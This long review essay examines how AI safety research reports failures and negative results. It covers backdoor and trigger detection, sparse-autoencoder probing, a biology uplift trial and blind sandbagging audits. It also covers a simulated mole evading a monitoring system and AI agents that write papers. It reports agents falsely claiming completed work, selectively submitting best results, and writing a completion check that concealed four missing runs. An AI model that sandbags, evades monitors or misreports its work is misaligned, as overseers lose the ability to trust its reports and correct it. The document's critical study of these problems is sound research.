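A separate experiment by Hughes and colleagues suggests why the searches fail. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

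In one model trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the median random token worked as a trigger 53% of the time. In another, trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. A search that rewards any string that works is unlikely to settle on the actual trigger when almost every string works. The second model may have learned to treat any added token as a trigger. In that case, a search that returned the "wrong" string would still have correctly identified the model as backdoored.

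According to the abstract, the ranking experiment "recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective". But the team added the trigger to the list being ranked and inserted it at the position used in training. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger or its position, so the experiment tests whether the ranking works, but not whether a defender could find the trigger.

The claim about effective backdoors also seems too strong. In a copy of OLMo-3-7B trained to mislabel harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 23rd. The strongest backdoor of that type in the same base model worked every time, although the paper doesn't make clear whether both results come from the same trained copy.

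Hughes and colleagues separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how far a candidate weakens the connection between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. They report that this removes most of the false candidates while keeping nearly all the triggers. The description of the method sets the cutoff at 0.70 of the normal value, but the results use 0.80. The paper gives no reason for the change and no count of triggers kept at either value, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on the cutoff.

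### Results that depend on how the models were trained

Researchers usually build their own test models, and a detector may work only on models built the same way. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo, Ren and Jia, 2025) found that detection performance depends heavily on how intensively the attacker poisons the model. A detector can therefore do well on a standard collection of models and badly on models with the same kind of backdoor but different training. Hughes and colleagues cite this paper and, in response, varied the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 10%, though most of their models use 10%.

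Khilar found a similar problem with clean models, using a method that examines a model's weights without running it. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how much fine-tuning has changed the early layers' response to it, compared with what is normal for clean models. A backdoored model should have an unusually high score for some part of its trigger. Khilar set the alarm threshold at the highest score from a separate group of clean models, and the method then flagged every backdoored model.

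Khilar states that the earlier false positive rate "was measured entirely within one training recipe". When Khilar tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, two were false positives, scoring 5% and 6% above the threshold.

The correction rescales the change in a model's weights to the size typical of clean models before comparing the model with the others. This reduced false alarms from 2 of 6 clean models to 0 of 6, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run. Khilar published the error and the correction together and recommends the corrected version for detection.

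That evidence supports the correction but isn't conclusive. With no false positives among six clean models, the Wilson interval for the false positive rate reaches 39%. Those six include the models that revealed the problem, so they are an easy test of the correction. A harder test would use new clean models that differ in other ways, such as the amount of training or the kind of data.

A second repair failed. Khilar's scan takes each token's highest score across several parts of the network. Khilar noticed that scanning more layers could hide a trigger that a narrower scan had found, because some layers produce high scores even in clean models. The repair divided each layer's scores by the highest score that a clean model produces there. With this change, the scan correctly identified the triggers of 3 of 8 ordinary backdoors, down from all 8. Results got worse on six of nine kinds of test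 and improved on none.

Khilar then investigated why dividing by the clean score failed. The layers with the highest scores in clean models also tend to contain the strongest traces of a trigger, since both depend on how much fine-tuning changes a layer. The division therefore removes much of the signal along with the noise. The clean scores were also unreliable, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same place in the network. Khilar treats the original diagnosis and the remedy as separate claims, and the diagnosis may still be correct even though the remedy didn't work.

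Khilar draws a similar distinction in a list of negative results. One variant of the method, which read a different combination of weights, did not work, but Khilar later found a bug in it and reclassified the idea as "untested rather than refuted". If the paper had listed it as a failure, other researchers might have abandoned an idea that nobody had properly tried.

Weight-based detectors may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another such detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar's own detector has been tested only on models of up to about half a billion parameters, and Khilar calls scale the paper's most important open question.

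### Whose method failed, and where the failure appears

| Study | What failed | Result | Where it appears | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | their own scanner | missed 5 of 41 fixed-output backdoors | results, with details in an appendix | traced to two steps |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | two rival scanners | lower detection rates than claimed | results | partly examined |
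| Haselhorst and colleagues | the first step of a rival's method | 1 relevant text in 512 | appendix, with a sentence in the main text | not tested |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | their own method, on censorship | no relevant group in DeepSeek's top ten | results table | not tested |
| Hughes and colleagues | gradient searches developed by others | no triggers recovered, but no counts given | abstract | supported by a related experiment |
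| Khilar | Khilar's own detector | 2 of 6 clean models flagged | list of contributions and detection section | correction tested |
| Khilar | Khilar's own repair | correct triggers fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8 | section on limits | examined with further measurements |

These papers explain failures in most detail when the method is the researchers' own, partly because they can see more of how it ran. Bullwinkel and colleagues could inspect the fragments and scores from every step of their scanner, so they could say where each trigger was lost. Someone who runs a rival's method may see only its final answer, and may have set it up badly. A report that someone else's method failed therefore needs at least as much evidence as a report that one's own did, including a check that the method still works in the conditions its creators used.

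The Haselhorst experiment shows how easily people can overstate such a result when they repeat it. One relevant text in 512 is weak evidence about leakage from one model. It isn't a test of Microsoft's scanner, because the team didn't run the scanner's usual sampling procedure or its later steps. The team describes the finding as weak evidence of memorisation and suggests combining the two methods, without claiming to have defeated the scanner.

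Researchers have an incentive to report their rivals' failures before their own, but four papers are too few to show whether this incentive affects where in a paper failures appear. Hughes and colleagues report in their abstract that gradient searches fail, but those searches were other people's methods. In the main text, they state just as plainly that one of their own hypotheses "fails". They had expected that removing parts of a network would damage backdoors more than general ability, but this was false for backdoors that change the tone of an answer. Khilar reports in the abstract that attackers who know the paper's own method can reduce its recovery of triggers to zero.

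Where a paper reports a failure affects what later readers learn about it. Khilar cites Microsoft's scanner as having found 36 of 41 backdoors with no false positives, and treats that result as the standard for other methods. The citation is accurate, but a reader who sees only those numbers won't learn that there were just 13 clean models, or that all 41 backdoors had the same trigger. Giving the number of clean models with the claim of no false positives would take only a few words.

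All four papers also report something that worked, whether a scanner, a new measurement or a collection of models. None is mainly about a detector that missed its target and was not fixed. They reveal much about how scans fail, but they can't show how often a team builds a detector, finds that it doesn't work, and publishes nothing.

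## Negative results published by other AI safety teams

Some safety teams have published studies whose main finding is that something didn't work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted one such finding on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The team had spent most of 2024 on a method for interpreting a model's activations, but a far simpler method outperformed it.

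### Sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, then approximately reconstructs the activations from those features. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as violence or a question mark.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so it is hard to say how good an SAE is. Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a practical task with measurable results. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with a goal as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already be useful on an easier task, or at least come close to the best existing tools.

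The task was to tell from a model's activations whether the person who wrote a prompt intended harm. The training prompts included ordinary instructions and harmful requests, some with jailbreaks added. The team also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

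The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts because it learns directly from the labels. They thought the SAE might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

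The linear probe also did best on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. (AUROC here measures how well a classifier ranks individual prompts, not whole models.) A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind but worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

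Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about how large the gap was. In their summary, they call the SAE classifiers "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar prompts, but in the detailed section they describe the remaining gap as generally small for classifiers with five or more features. They show these scores only in plots.

They do report numbers for a related test, in which they trained a linear probe on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE. Its score was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If that score is AUROC, as it is elsewhere in the post, the probe on the rebuilt activations would still rank about 95% of pairs correctly on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE failed only in comparison with a simpler method.

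The comparison also probably favored the linear probe slightly, because the team had first used an SAE to find and remove a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples had contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, though they think they could have found the flaw in other ways.

### Why the team wrote a post, and what it decided

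Smith and colleagues introduce their results as snippets that they didn't think suited a paper but that other researchers might find useful. They don't explain further. An earlier Google DeepMind progress update used the same format for work that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper", including replications and negative results.

A negative result on this subject can become a paper. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE classifiers with simple ones on many datasets and also found that the SAEs rarely did better. It was published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and Rajamanoharan worked on both projects. Breadth more likely explains why the DeepMind result appeared as a post, since it covers only one task. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing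 once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare them with. They had wanted SAEs to do better, but decided that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution".

The DeepMind post's informal format makes it less polished, and it still contains reminders to add missing cross-references. But the format let the team publish its change of plans together with the evidence, which a conference paper would rarely have room for.

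Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. They found their own experiment disheartening but did not think it justified the change by itself. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for classification, removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour. Smith and colleagues argue that any one failure might reflect a badly chosen task, but that if SAEs were a major advance, it should have been easier to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods.

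That argument depends on other groups publishing their failures as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* remarked at the time on "surprisingly few negative results" about SAEs on practical tasks. A team that had seen only the published successes might have continued working on SAEs.

Smith and colleagues speculate that the field has over-invested in SAEs, but they don't call the method useless or tell others to stop using it. They also admit that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will soon fix.

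### The dispute over what the experiment tested

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments that the experiment had tested a broader assumption, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He argued that this could be false even if an SAE broke a model's activations down perfectly into concepts people understand. Marks therefore thought the result counted more against interpretability in general than against SAEs. He also thought there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

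Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that the team had changed priorities because of several failures and known defects of SAEs, not just this experiment. Team members disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. But Nanda maintained that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a close second place, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were poorly trained or because "harmful intent" isn't a concept the model uses.

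Marks seems right about the classifiers limited to a few features. Smith and colleagues partly concede this in their post, writing that they are no longer sure even an ideal SAE should have won. They list several possible explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Accidental patterns in the data may also have features as tidy as the real ones. This is Duhem's problem again, because the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

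The test with rebuilt activations is harder to dismiss. Marks clarified that his objection applied to experiments that only restrict a classifier to a few SAE features, and the probe on rebuilt activations had no such restriction. It did worse because the SAE had lost information in the original activations. Marks agrees that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular, at least for anyone who had expected better.

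The two sides still disagree partly because they want to learn different things from the result. A team choosing its next project mainly needs to know whether a method beats the alternatives, and Nanda's reply answers that question. Researchers who want to improve the method, or to decide whether interpretability is worth pursuing at all, need to know why it did worse. Another commenter in the thread with Marks suggested a fairer test, using SAEs to predict what the model will do, such as refusing a request. SAE features are supposed to reflect the model's concepts, which may differ from those of the people who labelled the prompts.

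In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team now picks objective tasks that it can study on current models and that are relevant to a longer-term safety goal. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything true and useful.

Nanda also said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but that they do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This leaves SAEs with a narrower role in 2026, as a tool for exploring unfamiliar behaviour. The detection module in the constructed example is meant to detect something its designers have already named, so it would be sensible to compare it with a plain linear probe.

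### The biology uplift trial

A negative result is bad news for a team building a detector, but it can be reassuring for a team measuring a danger, which creates a different temptation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help AI adds to the tools people already have.

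The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

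Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) as its primary endpoint, or main outcome. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

So few people succeeded that the comparison had little statistical power. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Using the rate observed in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

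The trial refuted the team's original expectation if the effect is measured as a difference in success rates, but not if it is measured as a ratio. By the standard Newcombe method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group, which excludes the 22-point gain that the team had planned for. The planned rates also imply that the AI group would succeed about 2.1 times as often as the internet group. The interval for that ratio reaches 2.62, so the trial does not rule out the possibility that AI doubles a very small chance of success.

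Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combines the results of all five tasks. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the estimates for tasks with few successes draw partly on data from the others. The cell-growing task, in which more than half the participants succeeded, probably influences the result a good deal. For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

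| What Hong and colleagues estimated | Label in the paper | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, directly from the counts | pre-registered primary outcome | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three core tasks, from the Bayesian model | post-hoc | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A "typical" task, from the Bayesian model | post-hoc | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

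All three intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. The figure 2.62 appears twice, apparently by coincidence.

Hong and colleagues mostly set a good example in how they order and label their results. The abstract gives the primary result first, with its P-value, and then labels the pooled estimate "post-hoc". The results section keeps this order and uses "post-hoc" in a heading. They also explain that they added the model because low completion rates had weakened the planned tests.

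They also disclose two changes to the plan. They replaced the registered significance test with one better suited to small counts. After the trial ended, they lowered the success threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of its original value, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour one group.

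The labelling is inconsistent in places. The abstract also reports that people with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, but it doesn't call that analysis exploratory, although the discussion does. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but these aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

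Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance". In the full sample, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded at this task (P = 0.059). The difference was significant only among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The AI group finished this task about six days sooner, so the claim may well be true. But the team tested several secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, and "may have improved" would have fitted the evidence better.

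### How readers could misuse the trial

The trial had nine successes among 153 people, too few to show that AI gives beginners no help with dangerous biology. Someone who wants to play down the danger could still quote its result, 5.2% against 6.6%, as evidence for that claim.

Reporting that "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to produce a virus" would be just as misleading. The estimate of 1.42 is for a single hypothetical task, not the whole process, and the team chose the analysis after seeing that the planned one had given a weak result. That analysis still gives a probability of about 14% that AI doesn't help at all on such a task.

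A subtler mistake would be to treat 2.6 as a ceiling on the risk. Hong and colleagues encourage this a little by offering the bound as a baseline for policy discussions, but they also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since models, tools and users' skills are all changing. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025 and were available to participants only in the trial's last weeks. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models.

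The trial's advance registration is especially valuable because of who funded it. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, and those companies have an interest in a reassuring result. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. Readers who doubt that statement can check the main result against the registered plan.

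Access to mid-2025 models produced no detectable increase in the number of beginners who completed the core tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

### A blind test of sandbagging detection

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure closer to that of the constructed scan. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that it switches on the model's full ability. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

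The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models were made. Using transcripts, special prompts and activation probes, it classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. After the organisers allowed it to fine-tune the models, it identified that sandbagger and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so its final score was two out of five.

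Taylor and colleagues correctly describe these scores as worse than chance. But someone tossing a coin for each of five models would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first score is weak evidence that the methods actively mislead. In their commentary on the study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom write that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

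They also admit that they would rather have used several blue teams than changed the rules partway through. The organisers allowed fine-tuning after seeing the first score, although they didn't tell the blue team what it was. The blue team also had 80 more hours to work on the same models, so the improvement in score from one to two can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

After the game, the researchers tried more methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it also improved some honest models, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The researchers also found some suspicious SAE features related to errors, hedging and refusal. This fits Nanda's view of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but Taylor and Bloom call their search quick and worry that it left too much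 room for interpretation. The paper separates this later work from the blind test and warns that success with the answers known is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

Some accounts of the failure state it more prominently than others. In the paper's abstract, the researchers state that the blue team "could not reliably discriminate" sandbaggers from honest models. Taylor and Bloom write that the red team won, and give both scores near the top. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for a wider audience, reports "mixed success" across ten methods. It says that current methods may not be reliable enough but omits the scores, so its readers don't learn that the blue team at first misjudged four of the five models.

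## How a failed test is presented as a success, and how to prevent it

Researchers can present a failed test as a success without writing anything false. For example, the AI Security Institute's phrase "mixed success" was accurate but incomplete. Selective reporting means choosing what to report, or how to report it, based on the results. It doesn't require bad intentions. A team that has spent months on a scanner will look for something the scanner did well and will usually find it.

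The team in the constructed example clearly missed two of its three targets and can't tell whether it met the third. It could still write an encouraging paper in several ways, each of which has a safeguard.

### Leaving the study unpublished

The team can publish nothing, or publish only half the study, for instance in a paper that covers the scan but not the detection module. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) points out that other researchers then waste effort on methods already found to be inferior. A method may also have failed only because it was implemented poorly, and other researchers can't fix the implementation if they never hear about the failure.

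Unpublished failures also make published successes look more convincing than they should. Suppose 20 teams each try a worthless detector and publish only if it passes a statistical test that worthless detectors pass 5% of the time. On average, one team's detector will pass by luck. Readers will see one success and no failures, even though nobody has published a false number.

The safeguard is a public record that the study exists, made before anyone knows the result. Outsiders can then ask what became of it.

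### Changing the measure or the threshold

Switching the outcome measure means planning to judge a method by one number and then reporting another that looks better. The scan flagged nine models, seven of which had backdoors, so the team could report that 78% of its alarms were correct. The figure is high only because half the test models had backdoors. In a repository where 1% of models had backdoors, fewer than 4% of the same scan's alarms would be correct.

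To prevent this, a team can name its primary outcome before the test and report it first, as Hong and colleagues did in the biology trial. The team can still report the 78% further down.

The team could also keep lowering the alarm threshold until the scan flags 16 of the 20 backdoored models, then leave the extra false alarms out of the abstract.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes even a useless detector look better than chance. If a detector assigns random scores to 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, the best threshold for those scores will classify about 59% of the models correctly, on average. A threshold fixed beforehand would average 50%.

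A team should therefore set the alarm threshold on separate models, as Khilar did, and decide in advance what will count as success, including how to treat near misses. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents carry out research, had scientists edit the rules for each task. In one task, a ratio could be no higher than 2, and the scientist added that agents must state beforehand how they would classify a result such as 2.04 ± 0.1.

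### Reporting the best of many attempts

Building a detection module involves many choices, such as which layer to read and which classifier to train. A team can try 20 versions and report only the best. Suppose all 20 are worthless and independent of one another. Each one's AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are again the numbers of backdoored and clean models. For 20 of each, this is √(41/4,800), or about 0.092. The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the worthless detectors therefore has an expected AUROC of about 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.092, or 0.67.

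Suppose 20 detectors are no better than guessing, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test for being better than guessing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one passes 64% of the time. If the best detector has an AUROC of 0.67, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.84. A paper that reported only that detector would look like a modest success.

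Versions of the same module usually resemble one another, so testing 20 of them is less likely to produce a good score by chance than testing 20 independent detectors. But it's easy to try far more than 20. Gencoglu and colleagues describe "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, in which students change a model by trial and error until its score improves, then come up with an explanation.

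AI agents also report results selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and most of the claimed improvement disappeared without it.

A team that has tried many versions should report how many and correct for that number in its significance test. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, so the best version would need an AUROC of about 0.76 to pass. Testing only the best version on new models is better still, because a worthless detector would average 0.5 again. An ambitious target also helps. The team's 0.9 is more than four standard deviations above guessing, so even the best of 20 worthless detectors would almost never reach it.

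*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) suggests reporting the results for every reasonable combination of settings, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on one lucky choice.

### Choosing a weak baseline

A method can also look good because it is compared with a weak baseline. If the team trained a linear probe carelessly and it scored 0.50, the team could report that its module, at 0.58, "outperforms linear probing". Gencoglu and colleagues list poorly implemented baselines and extra training data for the new method among the common causes of misleading comparisons. The supposed advantage of 0.08 would also be smaller than the standard error of the module's score.

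The team should name its baseline in advance, train it on the same models, and put as much effort into tuning it as into tuning the module. One of the scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues set a stricter requirement for a task that tested whether a pattern in colour perception follows the eye's cone cells. The draft rules compared this explanation with a single alternative. The scientist replaced that alternative with five and required agents to judge the cone explanation against whichever did best.

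### Inventing the hypothesis afterwards

HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. Bell and Kampman quote the psychologist Norbert Kerr's warning that it "translates Type 1 errors into theory". A Type 1 error is a false positive, which is much harder to recognise once a plausible theory explains it.

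In the constructed example, the team could write, "We hypothesised that the scan would detect backdoors with fixed-string triggers. It found 88% of them." The scan did flag 7 of the 8 models with those triggers (95% interval about 53% to 98%), but the stated hypothesis is false, because the team's prediction covered all the backdoored models. This account leaves out the 12 topic backdoors, all of which the scan missed, and the idea about them that the team had set out to test.

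Deleting the false sentence wouldn't be enough. Readers who saw only the 88% would assume the team had planned to measure it, and would never learn about the target the team missed.

The 88% is still worth reporting. If the scan had flagged seven of the 20 backdoored models at random, all seven would have had fixed-string triggers only about once in 9,700 studies. Luck would be an unlikely explanation even if the team had tried several other ways of dividing up the models. The pattern also has an obvious explanation, because the scan looks for strings.

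The finding is a useful lead if the team labels it as exploratory, meaning that they noticed it after seeing the results. They could then predict that the scan will flag at least 80% of fixed-string backdoors and test this on new models. If the scan caught 16 out of 16, the whole 95% interval would be above 80%. If it kept missing one in eight, the team would need to test about 110 models for the whole interval to be above 80%.

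### Writing the plan first

Most of these safeguards work only if readers can tell what a team intended before it saw its results. The simplest way to show this is pre-specification, which means fixing the hypotheses, measures, thresholds and analysis in writing beforehand. For the constructed example, a full plan would also include the baseline, how many versions of the module the team may try, and what the team will do with a model whose backdoor fails the positive control.

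Preregistration means publishing such a plan, with a date, before running the experiment. The final paper can then cite the plan, and readers can compare the two.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before any results exist. Gencoglu and colleagues propose this for deep learning. Authors would submit a hypothesis and an experimental design, reviewers would suggest improvements, and the journal would publish accepted papers whatever the result. This removes much of the temptation to disguise a failure, and psychologists have used registered reports to publish more null findings. Bell and Kampman add that early feedback is especially useful in machine learning, where experiments can use a lot of expensive computing. A reviewer of the team's plan might have pointed out that 20 clean models were too few to test a 5% target, a mistake that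 preregistration alone would not have corrected.

Preregistration works less well in machine learning than in medicine because researchers can often run a pilot quickly and privately before they register a plan. Hong and colleagues could hardly have done this with an eight-week trial of 153 people. But a team with 40 models on its own servers can run a scan, look at the results and register a matching prediction the next morning, and the filing date won't show that the team had already seen the results.

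A team can partly avoid this problem by creating the test material after writing the plan, as Khilar did. It's more convincing if another group trains the models and withholds the answers, as the red team did in the sandbagging study. The team can then do pilot runs on older models without compromising the test.

Research that depends on trial and error may not be able to follow a plan. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that it may be hard to predict which settings will work. They suggest registering the method for choosing the settings, or running preliminary experiments and keeping them separate from the final test. Gencoglu and colleagues don't expect their scheme to suit every paper either, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

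Alfaqeeh and colleagues combined planning with trial and error when they wrote a program that traces numbers in agent-written papers back to the files that produced them. They fixed the program's strict settings before anyone had labelled a number as traceable or not, tried looser settings on part of the data, and froze those before drawing a new sample. During labelling, they noticed that the program was accepting copies of an agent's own paper as evidence, so they excluded such files. They report the change, when they made it, and that it didn't alter the results on their first test set. Readers need this information about any departure from a plan.

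### A prediction that came out reversed

Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, applied much of this to a simulation of a company with 100 employees, all played by one language model. In most runs, one employee was a mole trying to smuggle information out of the company. Some moles were also told to be cautious and unremarkable. Each employee could name a colleague as suspicious, and a monitoring system ranked everyone by suspicion.

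Ferrel wrote down five hypotheses, the tests for each, and rules for excluding runs. Before the first of 100 runs, Ferrel recorded a hash of the document, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper gives a separate verdict on each hypothesis:

| Prediction | Result | Ferrel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The system ranks an ordinary mole no differently from chance | median rank 51 of 100 | supported |
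| Caution changes the mole's rank by no more than 5 places | average changes between −6.0 and +0.7 in four analyses | supported in three, not supported in one |
| More colleagues suspect the mole than a random innocent employee | median of 0 colleagues against 2 | not supported, direction inverted |
| Communication is about as unevenly spread as in a real company's email | unevenness of 0.21 against 0.73, with a permitted gap of 0.10 | fail |
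| The first result also holds with another language model | not run | pending |

The third prediction was the reverse of what happened, as colleagues suspected the moles much less than they suspected innocent employees. The number of suspicious colleagues has an AUROC of about 0.15 as a mole detector. Ferrel could have written the paper as if the prediction had been that moles would escape notice, but states in the abstract that the prediction was the opposite. The check on communication also failed, and the plan, fixed in advance, required Ferrel to respond by limiting all claims to the simulated company.

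A log lists six deviations and problems and, for most of them, the effect on the results. In one run, for example, the script fired the employee who happened to be the mole before the period under study, so Ferrel excluded that run from two analyses. In 23 of the 40 runs with cautious moles, the mole's messages failed an audit of whether it was really behaving cautiously. Ferrel reports the second prediction with and without those runs, as planned, but was the only person who rated the messages.

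The plan didn't prevent every problem. The abstract reports that the average change in rank was within five places in all the analyses, but one of them gave six. Ferrel calls this a "margin technicality" and relies on the analysis of all the runs, which the plan had made secondary. The 95% intervals in all four analyses also extend beyond 15 places in one direction, so the data can't show that caution changes the rank by less than five places, and it would have been better to call the result inconclusive.

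The reversed result has a similar problem. All the moles in that comparison came from runs where employees did not see one another's suspicions, and half of the moles had no instructions to be cautious. Yet Ferrel draws conclusions about cautious moles and about systems in which suspicion spreads between colleagues. Testing either conclusion would require a new experiment.

Readers can find these problems because Ferrel published the predictions and the results side by side. But they have to trust Ferrel about when the plan was written, because the paper mentions no independent registry.

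### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents now write whole papers, and their readers may never look at the code. *Into the Unknown* (Lee and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers with code and logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each paper against a list of conditions that the scientists had edited.

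None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, for which a single failed item was enough. Lee and colleagues sort the defects into seven overlapping categories. Going by their names, three of these concern selective reporting:

| Defect | Papers out of 135 | Form of selective reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between paper and code | 90 | – |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | – |
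| False claims of completed work | 68 | – |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | tuning a method on its own test |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | presenting results too favourably |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | weak or wrong baseline |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | – |

So the agents' most common defects were cruder than selective reporting. A claim to have run an experiment that never took place is simply false. But the two kinds of defect can be hard to tell apart. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A number from the wrong run could be a mistake, or it could have been chosen because it looked better, and the classification alone doesn't show which.

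The figure of 114 also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers in a different software setup, it passed twice as many. Lee and colleagues write that a closer study of 64 papers covered all nine agents, but their list of those papers includes only seven of the agents.

In one of those 64 cases, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion check that used the program's list, and the check reported that all 41 runs had finished. Checking against the original plan would have revealed the four missing runs. A team listing its own deviations should also work from the plan, because runs it forgot to launch won't appear in its log.

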